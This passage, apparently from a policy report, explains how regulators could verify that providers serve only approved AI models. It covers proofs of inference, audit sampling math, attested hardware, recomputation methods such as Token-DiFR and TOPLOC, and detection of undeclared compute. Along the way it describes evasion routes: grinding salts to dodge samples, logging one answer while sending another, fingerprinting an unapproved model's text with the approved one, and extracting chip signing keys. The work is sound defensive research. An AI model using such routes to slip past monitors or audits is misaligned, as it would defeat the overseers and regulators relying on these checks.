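VerInf and FlashProve both proved inference from the same model. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf. Infobae doesn't say what hardware VerInf used, so better chips may account for part of the difference.

Several systems have proved inference for versions of GPT-2. ZKML took about an hour for one run, and in 2025 zkGPT took 21.8 seconds for an input that Xia and colleagues infer was 32 tokens long. DeepProve needs about a third of a second per token at its fastest. Proving has become faster, but the three systems ran on different computers, and only DeepProve covers a whole generated answer.

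Dividing proving time by the number of weights and tokens gives a rough comparison between systems that proved different models. By this measure, Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though Sable ran on a newer chip and did not hide the weights. Attestable and FlashProve both used an H100, and they handle a similar number of weights per second if we count only the weights used for each token (all 31 billion in Gemma 4 and about 17 billion in Llama 4 Maverick). Attestable did so on much longer texts, which are harder to prove, but nobody outside the company can rerun its test.

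The zkPyTorch figure of 150 seconds per token is a poor baseline for measuring Attestable's speedup. The implied gain is nearly 8,000 times, but noze points out that the hardware, model and conditions all differ, and that the zkPyTorch preprint describes no experimental setup.

"Tokens per second" also has more than one meaning. FlashProve's 110 tokens include the prompt, although its default proof covers only the last token. Systems that prove only part of the calculation should be compared separately. For example, *Seal, Then Sample* handled a 70-billion-weight model, but according to Song it proved 5 of the model's 163 blocks, in 1,259 seconds.

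Developers often state how much computing a proof takes as a multiple of ordinary running time, and their baselines differ. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. But Ticong reports that vLLM was only processing prompts, which a chip does many tokens at a time. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple for a full chat service would be lower. Solberg reports a multiple of 41 to 50 for Sable, but he compares it with his own serving program, which under heavy load takes 2.7 times as long to process prompts as a standard program running an 8-bit version of the model.

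### Proving every answer

Suppose the provider handles 10 million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply combined, for a total of 10.24 billion tokens. One H100 running FlashProve can prove about 9.5 million tokens a day, so proving everything would take about 1,077 H100s running continuously. Processing the same text as prompts would take about 15 H100s, since proving uses 72 times as much GPU time.

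The inspector would receive 188 terabytes of proofs a day and need about 2,400 processor cores to check them.

Few providers would accept the cost of proving every answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* predicts that political and commercial acceptance will depend on verification adding less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Sampling can bring the cost of proving down to that level. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) explains that when a provider proves only sampled answers and binds the rest to a chain of hashes, the average cost per request falls as it samples fewer answers. The auditor then has a statistical guarantee rather than proof of every answer.

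### Drawing answers from a committed log

The provider must fix the contents of its log before anyone knows which answers the inspector will check. A daily inspection could work as follows:

1. The provider gives each request a number and records its input, answer and any random values. It hashes each record together with a secret random number, called a *salt*.
2. At midnight, it combines the hashes into a Merkle tree and publishes the root and the number of entries.
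3. An hour later, an independent service publishes a random number.
4. The inspector's software uses this number to pick the entries.
5. The provider opens those entries, shows that they belong to the published tree, and proves each answer.

*ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies this method to fine-tuning, uses salts of 256 random bits, so nobody can guess a short record from its hash.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a way to choose which records to audit. Its software hashes each record's hash together with the public random number and treats the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the published audit rate, the record is in the sample. A rate of 0.003% would select about 300 records from 10 million requests. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the operator cannot quietly audit fewer answers or pick the ones that suit it.

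The random number has to come from an outside source. If the software derived the sample from the root of the tree, a dishonest provider could keep changing one salt to get a new root until the sample missed all its false answers. With 1% of the answers false and 299 draws, this would take about 20 attempts on average. Song reports that each attempt against *Seal, Then Sample*'s own method of choosing blocks takes only 12.5 milliseconds, so that system needs outside randomness too.

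A provider could also log an answer from the approved model and send the customer a different one. The inspector should make some requests from ordinary accounts and compare the signed replies with the log. The inspector needs other evidence for answers that never enter the log.

### How many answers to draw

Let *f* be the share of log entries that are false, meaning that the approved model did not produce the logged answer from the logged input. One random draw misses the false entries with probability 1 − *f*. If the inspector makes *k* draws, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so her chance of finding at least one false answer is

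*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

This assumes she could draw the same entry twice. If she can't, her chance is slightly higher, but the difference is negligible in a log of 10 million entries.

To reach a 95% chance, she needs (1 − *f*)^*k* to be at most 0.05, so *k* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). For *f* = 1% this gives 298.1, which she rounds up to 299. For small *f*, she can divide 3 by *f* instead.

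| Share of answers that are false | False answers per day, out of 10 million | Checks for a 95% chance | Proving time on one H100 | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 29 | 4.5 minutes | 44 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 46 minutes | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 4,603 |

The number of proofs doesn't depend on the size of the log. A service with 100 million daily requests needs the same 299 proofs as one with 10 million, so the relative burden is lighter for large providers. In the running case, generating the proofs takes 46 minutes on one H100, about 0.2% of the GPU time needed to process the day's text as prompts. The inspector downloads 5.6 GB of proofs and can check them all in under two hours on a single processor thread. At 13 batches a day, the provider would take more than a century to reach the limit on its weight commitment.

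A provider with at least 1% false answers would fail an inspection of 299 proofs at least 95% of the time, but one with 0.1% false answers would pass about three times in four. Passing all 299 does not mean that the provider is 95% likely to be honest.

The chance of catching a violation grows with repeated daily inspections. If a provider falsifies 0.1% of its answers every day, an inspector who checks 299 answers a day has a 26% chance of catching it on the first day and about a 95% chance within ten days. But sampling is weak against rare violations. If the provider serves an unapproved model to one favoured customer who makes 100 requests a day, the same inspector has a 0.3% chance of catching it on a given day and about a 66% chance over a year.

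An inspector can do better if she has some idea where to look. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests that clients concentrate their samples on the parts of a computation that matter most to them. Similarly, an inspector could sample separately from groups such as large customers, new accounts and each data centre. If the favoured customer belongs to a group that makes 10,000 requests a day, its 100 requests are 1% of the group, and 299 draws from that group give her a 95% chance of picking at least one of them in one day. This works only if she chooses the groups using information that the provider cannot manipulate.

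The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false answer. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a check by the probability *d* that it catches a false answer and the probability that it wrongly flags an honest one. With an imperfect check, the inspector should replace *f* with *d* × *f*. If a tolerant rule catches only half of the substitutions, she needs 598 checks instead of 299. For a strict proof of every token, *d* is practically 1.

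### The cost of answers nobody checks

The provider doesn't know which answers the inspector will check, so it has to produce all of them in a form it can prove. Producing them this way can cost much more than the proofs.

With FlashProve or Sable, the provider has to serve the whole-number model to everyone. Solberg measured the effect on speed using one chip handling 32 requests at a time, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. His whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B produced 213 tokens a second, counting the time to read the prompts, while an 8-bit floating-point version produced 366. At that load, the provider would need about 1.7 times as many chips. Better software might close some of the gap. With one request at a time, the whole-number version generated replies slightly faster than the 8-bit version.

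Song's design keeps the ordinary model but records values while it runs. In Song's tests on a model with 4 billion weights, recording slowed the service by about 1% for a single short request and 13% for eight long ones.

The provider also has to store its records until the inspection is over. The prompts and replies take little space. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing design that also stores some of the model's scores, estimates about 1 KB per token. At 10.24 billion tokens a day, that is about 10 terabytes a day.

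Checking fewer answers reduces only the cost of producing proofs, so a regulator comparing proposals should ask for that cost separately from the cost of being ready to produce them.

### Deterring a provider that must stay hidden

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied *covert adversaries*, who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. A provider of this kind is deterred when *P* × *L* > *G*, where *P* is the chance of detection, *L* is the provider's loss if caught, and *G* is its expected gain from cheating.

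Most commercial providers fit this description. Suppose a regulator could fine a provider €15 million, the fixed amount in the EU AI Act, for serving an unapproved model. With a 95% chance of detection, the expected fine is €14.25 million. Even 30 checks a day would give a 26% chance of catching a provider with 1% false answers, for an expected fine of €3.9 million. Using a cheaper model for 1% of its answers would save the provider at most 1% of its serving costs, which is usually far less than the expected fine.

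A provider would have to substitute many answers to save much money, so a few checks would expose it. If it substituted half of its answers, five checks would find at least one substitution 97% of the time. Larger samples are needed to catch providers with other motives, such as giving a few customers a more dangerous model.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that detection rates understate the deterrent effect because a single detection permanently destroys trust, in addition to bringing a fine. Similarly, the *System overview* argues that a state secretly breaking an agreement has to stay hidden every time, while an openly hostile one can attack as often as it likes.

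Deterrence is weaker when the gain is very large or the provider doesn't expect to be around to face the penalty. A government that believed a few weeks of secret use would give it a decisive military advantage might accept a 95% chance of detection. Deterrence is also weaker if the provider can explain failures away. If investigators accept an innocent explanation for half of the real violations they find, the provider's expected loss falls by half.

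### When a check fails

The *System overview* warns that inspections become much less effective if a cheater can blame a malfunction, and that false alarms will soon wreck the agreement if the inspector treats every technical fault as a violation. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what honest failures look like, and agreeing on an investigation process that concludes whether the cause was error or malice.

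Asking the provider to prove the answer again is a good first step because it separates faults in the proving process from faults in the answer.

| Cause of the failure | Result of a second proof | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged file or crash while proving | Passes | A matching entry in the outage log |
| Memory error while the model was writing | Fails again | Other failures on the same machine, but not elsewhere |
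| Software update that changed the rounding | Fails again | Failures on many machines from the date of the update |
| Unapproved model | Fails again | More failures for the same customers or data centre |

A second failure still has several possible explanations, so the inspector should check more log entries from the same machine, customer and hour. The provider has already committed to the log, so it cannot change the neighbouring answers. An isolated memory error will rarely affect those answers, but a substituted model probably will. *Seal, Then Sample* has a similar option for the calculation behind a single answer. After a sampled proof, the verifier can require proofs of all the remaining blocks against the same commitments.

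If the evidence points to a software update, the provider should be able to reproduce the answers by running the approved weights with the updated program. An evaluator can watch this on the provider's premises. An honest mistake of this kind still breaches the register's terms, since the provider used a procedure nobody had approved, but it deserves a different penalty from a secret substitution.

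A failure is more suspicious when honest providers rarely fail. At Song's target of one missing proof per million responses, an inspector who checks 299 answers a day would see an honest failure about once in ten years, and two on the same day would almost never happen by chance. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, she would expect about three failures every day, and a provider could hide a fair amount of cheating among them.

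A regulator that forgives one failure per inspection would need a larger sample, because it would have to catch a cheater twice. If 1% of the answers are false, a 95% chance of finding at least two of them takes 473 checks, compared with 299 for finding at least one. The regulator should still record each forgiven failure, or a provider could fail once at every inspection without penalty.

Both sides should agree on these rules before the first inspection. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, an *audit contract* for each model states the approved weights, software, decoding settings and hardware types, as well as the comparison method, how long to keep evidence and how to appeal. For the approved list, the contract should also set the deadline for proofs and the number of extra draws after a failure. It should treat an entry that the provider cannot open as a failed check. Otherwise, the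 provider could claim to have lost any records that would incriminate it.

### What inspectors see of users' prompts

The log contains people's medical questions, business plans and private messages. To check a FlashProve proof, the inspector needs the exact tokens of the prompt and the reply, so she cannot black out names.

Sampling limits this exposure. With 299 draws from 10 million requests, each request has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of selection. But if someone makes 20 requests a day, there is roughly a one in five chance that an inspector will read at least one of them within a year. Drawing more often from particular groups raises the risk for their members.

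The inspector can avoid reading users' text by checking only her own requests. In *IMMACULATE*, an auditor sends queries as an ordinary user would, then identifies herself once the replies arrive and immediately asks for proofs. The detection formula still applies, but *f* is now the share of false answers among requests like hers. Her requests will never show whether the provider treats a favoured customer differently. She could use them for routine inspections and open real users' entries only when she has a reason to.

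A proof could also keep the text secret. The provider would prove that a given hash in the log was computed from some input and answer, and that the approved model produced that answer from that input. The input and answer would join the weights in the witness, and the proof would also have to cover the hashing of the log entry. NanoZK can already hide a prompt from the verifier, but FlashProve has no such setting. Batches need particular care because one proof may cover several people's requests. Solberg warns that, without zero knowledge, a batch in Sable reveals its prompts to everyone who verifies it.

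The sealed facilities in the main plan of the *System overview* would keep the text on the provider's premises. Equipment inside would check the sampled records and release only a result in a format both sides have agreed on. The inspector might learn that 299 of 299 answers passed, without reading any of them. She would have to trust the sealed equipment instead of her own verifier, and the provider would have to trust it not to leak.

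Whichever method the regulator chooses, the provider has to keep users' text long enough for the draw, the proofs and any appeal. A short inspection cycle lets the provider delete most of that text sooner. If the inspector draws from each day's log the next morning, the provider can delete most of the log within days and keep only the sampled entries until the case is closed.

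## Choosing between proofs, attested hardware and recomputation

Two alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs, *attested hardware* and *recomputation*, also let an inspector check which model produced an answer. Attested hardware signs a report of the software it is running. Recomputation means running the approved model again on the same input and comparing the results. Both work with ordinary floating-point models and with conversations longer than FlashProve's limit, and both take far less computing than a proof. But attested hardware requires the inspector to trust a chip maker, and recomputation requires somebody other than the provider to run the model.

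### How attested hardware works

Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early design for protecting weights and users' data, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) summarises. It works in four steps:

1. As the server starts, a security chip hashes each stage of the software and combines the hashes into one value. Changing any stage changes that value.
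2. The chip signs the value. The report also shows that debugging features, which could let an operator look inside the running program, are off.
3. A key server compares the report with the value it expects from the reviewed software. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.
4. A small program called the loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. It accepts only code signed by Anthropic's build system, so several engineers have reviewed everything it runs.

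The rest of the inference software stays outside the protected part and handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. Anthropic chose a separate loader because not all AI chips could attest to their own state.

Some newer chips can sign reports about the hardware and software in use. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a procedure in which the main processor signs a report on the software that started, and the AI chip signs a second report showing that it is a genuine Nvidia model running in its protected mode. The second report includes a random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

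A report on the software is not evidence about the weights unless the software checks them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attested software contains the expected hashes of the weight files. A start-up program compares the downloaded files with these hashes before it lets the model load. An inspector could therefore use a hash in the regulator's register to confirm the weights without seeing them.

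The same approach can cover parts of the product that FlashProve leaves out. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes a list of approved models, system prompts and supporting software, similar to the regulator's approved list. Anyone can check the published list against the attestation.

The inspector still has to connect a particular answer to the attested machine. The protected software could create a signing key, include the public key in its report, and sign every answer together with its input. Ansari found no major provider that offered such a certificate for each answer, and estimated that the method needed five to ten more years of research and development.

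Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by independent parties. A regulator with its own key server could keep a cloud company from running an unapproved version of an encrypted model. It could not stop the developer from doing so, because the developer has an unencrypted copy and doesn't need the key. For the approved list, the signed report is therefore more useful than control of the keys.

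### Speed, memory and physical access

Attestation slows a model only slightly when the software is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same models on the same server with protection on and off. With protection on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four of Nvidia's B200 chips and about 3% slower on eight. Poorly configured software reduced speed by 30% to 40%. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protection was secure rather than testing it.

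Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips, so the size of the model matters. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 TB of usable memory, or 183 GB per chip. A model with a trillion weights would fit on one server at one byte per weight, with some room for the conversations it is handling, but would need a second server at two bytes per weight. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to make fast. Their results supersede a statement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that protected mode did not yet work across several chips.

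With attested hardware, the inspector has to trust the company that made the chips and their signing keys, whoever reviewed the attested software, and whoever has physical access to the machines. Companies mostly use this hardware to protect a customer's data from the operator of a rented server. In the running case, however, the provider under inspection may own the server.

An owner can open the machine, attach equipment to it and take as long as necessary. An owner who extracted a chip's signing key could sign reports for software that never ran, and the inspector couldn't tell them from real ones. Anthropic's design leaves physical security to the companies that run the data centres. A regulator could do the same if the provider rents its chips from an independent company, or could add seals, cameras and surprise visits.

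A signed report also covers only the machine that signed it. A provider could show the inspector an attested server and run another model elsewhere. The inspector could detect this only with other evidence, such as data from network taps or power sensors.

### Running the model again

Recomputation is simpler in principle. A verifier with the approved weights takes an input and an answer from the provider's log, runs the model, and checks whether it would have produced that answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that this is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.

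Anyone can recompute the outputs of a model with public weights. For a secret model, Karvonen and colleagues say their method lets a provider check its own service but doesn't let outsiders do so. A regulator would need an evaluator to run the model, either on the provider's premises or in a sealed facility. The evaluator should first hash the weights and compare the result with the register. Otherwise, the provider could hand over the same unapproved model it is serving, and every answer would match.

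Ordinary floating-point software can't be relied on to produce an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different answers. Rounding differences are one cause. In mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can also affect which experts handle a token. Special software can fix the order of the arithmetic so that the same chip always gives the same result. If a regulator required such software, the evaluator could check for an exact match. But large providers use several kinds of chip and their own software, so the evaluator will usually have to allow for some differences.

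### Setting the tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, removes most of the freedom that random sampling gives a provider. Many serving programs pick each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. An evaluator that knows the *seed*, the number that generates the noise, can reproduce the noise exactly, which leaves only rounding differences in the scores.

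Suppose the model gives "safe" a score of 5.0 and "unsafe" 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The totals are 5.2 and 5.1, so the evaluator expects "safe". If the provider's log has "unsafe", the difference is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the log has a word with a total of 2.0, the difference is 3.2, which rounding almost certainly doesn't explain. The evaluator averages these differences over many tokens, capping the extreme ones, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

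To find out what honest runs produce, the researchers ran three models of 8 to 30 billion weights on two kinds of chip, with different ways of dividing the work. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in these runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Token-DiFR detected compression of the weights to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory at 8 bits.

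The tolerance depends heavily on which honest runs are used to measure it. For the 30-billion-weight model, a second serving program, run honestly, differed from the first about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did. The main results exclude that program, but the mix of chips still hid a small increase in *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the output is. When the evaluator used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change. A regulator should therefore name the permitted chips and software before anyone measures the tolerance.

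The seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures only how likely the model was to write each token. The researchers fooled that test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average likelihood matched the original model's, but Token-DiFR still detected it. However, the provider has to record its seeds, and the client should help to determine them, as in Sable. Greedy decoding needs no seed, but if an inspector tests only greedy answers, the provider can use the approved model for those and a model that needs less compute for the rest.

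Token-DiFR works best against a change that affects every answer. If a provider makes a subtle change to one answer in a hundred, an average over 5,000 tokens will mostly reflect unaltered answers. The sampling formula would then overstate the inspector's chance of detecting the change. The researchers' main tests did not include a copy fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests, the substitute a safety regulator would worry about most.

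### Fingerprints of the calculation

Intermediate values reveal more than the finished text, but they take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider keep only the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values change little when the order of the arithmetic changes. The software stores each set as the coefficients of a polynomial in 258 bytes.

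The verifier runs the model on the same text and compares the resulting values with the stored ones. Computers store a floating-point number as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and digits. The test fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much on average. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when they used another model.

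There is good evidence that TOPLOC detects large changes, but only weak evidence that it detects small ones. Ong and colleagues expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

The fingerprint does not show which model wrote the text, which is a more serious problem for a regulator. A provider could let an unapproved model write the answer, then have the approved model read it and produce genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues found this weakness in all methods of this kind, including their own Activation-DiFR, which detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. These methods still give some protection to a customer worried about getting a cheaper model than the one they paid for, because the provider has to run the expensive one. A safety regulator also needs to check that the approved model chose the tokens.

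*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with text that strangers generated on their own computers. Validators can check a random selection of that text, reward valid work and penalise invalid work. The project checked sampling separately.

### Checking a few paths through the model

Recomputing even one answer requires the whole model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, designed a check that needs only a small part of it:

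1. The provider commits to the weights in advance. After each answer, it commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation.
2. The verifier randomly picks one value in the output, then one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. The provider reveals the values along this path, everything that fed into them, and the weights involved.
4. The verifier recalculates each value on the path and checks that it matches.

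For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to make the commitment. The zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same computer. The new method's proofs were larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB, but took 12 milliseconds to check instead of 2.4 seconds.

The method is this fast because it checks very little of the calculation. It is meant to catch a provider that runs the wrong model without forging any values, since two models that behave differently usually have different values at many points. When the researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, they found a measurable difference on every path they tried. Their attempts to forge intermediate values that would fit the approved weights did not come close on any of about 3.5 million paths.

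A cleverer provider could change only one value in a layer of 4,096. A random path would then have a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that value, so the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detecting the change. That could mean up to 42 GB of data for one answer. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

The method also reveals some of the weights at every check, so it suits a company that buys inference on a public model better than a regulator inspecting a secret model.

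The paper's second protocol could help when a provider and an evaluator disagree about an answer. Each commits to its own record of the calculation. A referee compares the two records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they first diverge, and so on until one step is left. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons. The referee then recalculates that step to see who is right. The protocol requires at least one party to be honest. Both must also use arithmetic that gives identical results, because rounding could otherwise make two honest parties disagree.

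### Hiding test questions in encrypted prompts

Some systems run a model on encrypted text, so the provider never sees the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to test the provider. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the encrypted prompt, arranged so they don't affect the answer. A trusted party has already calculated the approved model's scores for many such sets of three. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the approved model on every token or risk giving the wrong scores.

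This test is sensitive to small changes in the model. Honest runs differed from the stored scores by at most 10.9 on the researchers' measure. A model fine-tuned for a single step differed by at least 471, and one compressed to 8 bits by at least 3,499. These were small models, with at most 8 billion weights.

With some kinds of encryption, though, the provider can skip tokens and hope that they are not the test. If it skips one token out of 131, it has a 98% chance of going undetected. In a second protocol, the user adds one of 100 noise patterns to every ordinary token, and a small program identifies the pattern from the results. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern.

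The program identifies the pattern correctly about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in 72% of honest runs on a 128-token prompt. A user who required every token to match would therefore reject most honest runs of that length.

In tests, the second protocol used an encryption system that divides the calculation between two computers. It took 22 seconds to generate one token on Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM needed 370 seconds to prove one. For 100 tokens, the times were 38 minutes and about ten hours. The claim that the method is about 15 times faster than zero-knowledge proofs is based on this comparison, but newer proof systems such as FlashProve are faster than zkLLM.

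The method also requires that the two computers' operators not share what they know, and that the weights be public. Encryption also makes a safety regulator's job harder, because a provider that cannot read prompts cannot filter out dangerous ones.

### When a zero-knowledge proof is worth the trouble

The approved list already depends on a trusted third-party evaluator to confirm each commitment. If the regulator trusts that evaluator to examine the weights once, it could also let the evaluator recompute answers from the provider's log.

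Reprocessing the 299 answers from the earlier example would take about 40 seconds on one H100, compared with 46 minutes to prove them. Both times are short enough that the difference matters little. The bigger advantage of recomputation is that the provider could keep serving its ordinary floating-point model. Recomputation is the better choice today for a domestic regulator with legal powers to enter a company's premises, provided that the regulator measures the tolerance on the substitutes it cares about.

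The case for zero-knowledge proofs is stronger when no evaluator has everyone's trust. With recomputation, a foreign government or a court has to take the evaluator's word for the result at every inspection. Anyone can check a proof, even someone who distrusts the provider, its chips and the evaluator's later conduct. Proofs also reduce the number of people who handle the weights and the number of occasions when the weights could leak.

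This matters most between rival states. Neither side would hand over its weights, and neither would readily accept reports signed by the other side's chips, because the other government might be able to order the manufacturer to sign false ones. They would still have to agree on who confirms the first commitment, but that confirmation could happen once, under close joint supervision.

In September 2026, Ansari estimated that attested inference was two to three years from readiness and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten. He rated twenty mechanisms and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model. His estimate for zero-knowledge proofs was partly based on researchers having demonstrated them only on small models. FlashProve changed that two months later, but it is still a research prototype and would need years of engineering and testing before a treaty could rely on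 it.

| Method | Who sees the weights | Whom the inspector must trust | Cost | Readiness | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Provider; evaluator at approval | Whoever confirmed the commitment | About 72 times the GPU time of processing the text | Research prototype at 400 billion weights | Rival states; disputes over a domestic regulator's findings |
| Attested hardware | Provider; evaluator at approval | Chip maker, software reviewers, whoever has physical access | About 1–3% slower if well configured | Chips on sale; few AI services offer it | Customer contract, with chips in an independent data centre |
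| Recomputation with Token-DiFR | Whoever reruns the model | That party | One extra pass for each sampled answer | Open-source software available | Domestic regulator; customers of public models |
| TOPLOC | Whoever reruns the model | That party; does not show who wrote the text | One extra pass and 8 bytes per token | In use for a decentralised training project | Customer contract for a public model |
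| Path sampling | Verifier sees a part at each check | Whoever published the commitment; weak against a provider that forges values | Milliseconds and 3.4 MB for a model with 7 billion weights | Research prototype | Customer contract for a public model |
| Tests in encrypted prompts | Everyone | Maker of the stored scores; operators who must not collude | 22 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights | Research prototype | Customer who also needs to hide prompts |

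## Finding computation that was never declared

Zero-knowledge proofs, attested hardware and recomputation all help an inspector establish which model produced an answer she already knows about. But the provider may run only approved models, so one unapproved model on one rack of servers breaks the rule, however many valid proofs the provider has for other answers. To check the rule, the inspector needs a complete account of the provider's chips and what they did.

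### Why a proof cannot show that nothing else ran

A provider's proof doesn't show when, where or on which machine the inference ran. The provider could have generated the answer in March on chips in Oregon and proved it in June on chips in Norway, and the proof would still be valid. If the inspector includes a fresh random number in her request, she learns that the response is recent, but not which chips produced it.

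Suppose the provider runs the approved model on one rack and an unapproved model on another. It could make the same proofs about the approved model's answers if the second rack were empty, so no check of those proofs can reveal the unapproved model. Requiring a proof for every answer doesn't help either, because the inspector can only ask for proofs of answers she knows exist.

A committed log has the same gap, because the provider writes it and can leave computations out. The inspector therefore needs evidence from a source the provider doesn't control.

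### How much room the proofs leave

A compute budget shows how large the gap can be. Assume that the provider has 10,000 chips, that each can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, and that the provider can use 40% of this capacity. In a day, the chips can perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Assume also that customers' prompts and replies add up to a trillion tokens a day, and that the approved model uses 17 billion weights for each token. At two FLOP per weight, serving them takes

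10^12 × 2 × 17 × 10^9 = 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Even if the provider proved every answer, which would take about 105,000 H100s at FlashProve's speed, the proofs would account for only a tenth of the budget. There are at least three possible explanations for the other 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP:

- The chips were idle for most of the day.
- The provider served its customers inefficiently. If its software used only 4% of each chip's capacity, the trillion tokens would keep all 10,000 chips busy for nearly the whole day.
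- The provider was training another model. At this rate, a training run would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 32 days.

The inspector can tolerate a small unexplained remainder if she is looking for a large training run. With 5% of the budget unexplained, a secret run at this site would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. But if a company had twenty such sites and could spread the run across all of them, 5% at each site would be enough to reach that total in about a month.

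A compute budget is much less useful for catching a small service run in secret. If a favoured customer sends an unapproved model of the same size 100 requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens, each day's answers take about nine seconds of one chip's time, which is too little for any meter to pick up. The inspector has a better chance of finding the model by checking the servers' memory, examining the traffic it produces, or talking to somebody who knows about it.

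### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that:

1. the work a company or state declares is the work it did;
2. the declared models, data and code have the required properties;
3. known data centres did no large undeclared work;
4. nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

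Proofs of inference help inspectors check declared computation, but inspectors must also find hidden data centres. A rational cheat will exploit whichever task they do worse, so its chance of being caught is roughly their chance of success at that task. If inspectors can't find hidden data centres, better proofs will hardly improve the regime. A cheat could also stay just below the permitted limit in both known and hidden data centres. Because the two amounts could add up, Baker and colleagues suggest setting each limit at half the amount that would count as a serious violation.

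They focus on rules about thousands of AI chips running for months, and propose six *layers*, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work the chips recorded, including records the owner withheld | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
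| Power meters and other sensors, combined with recomputation | Chip time that the declared work doesn't explain | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that an employee knows about | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

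Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, though most of these solutions are still only designs. The researchers expect determined states to be able to evade the chip, tap and sensor layers until there is substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

### Registering chips and inspecting sites

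A chip register lists each AI chip's owner and location, ideally from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If 1% of the registered chips have gone to a secret site, 299 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This works even if the owner has spread the missing chips across many small sites. Each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy, or the owner could present a substitute.

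The register would miss smuggled chips and any that a state made in a secret factory. A new register would also have to trace chips that had already been sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

To find undeclared data centres, inspectors have to look for the buildings. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can point to suspicious sites, as can news reports and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment. But these methods may miss a data centre that is underground, underwater or disguised as something else. At known sites, inspectors could check the buildings against their design plans, partly during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. This could reveal a hidden room full of servers.

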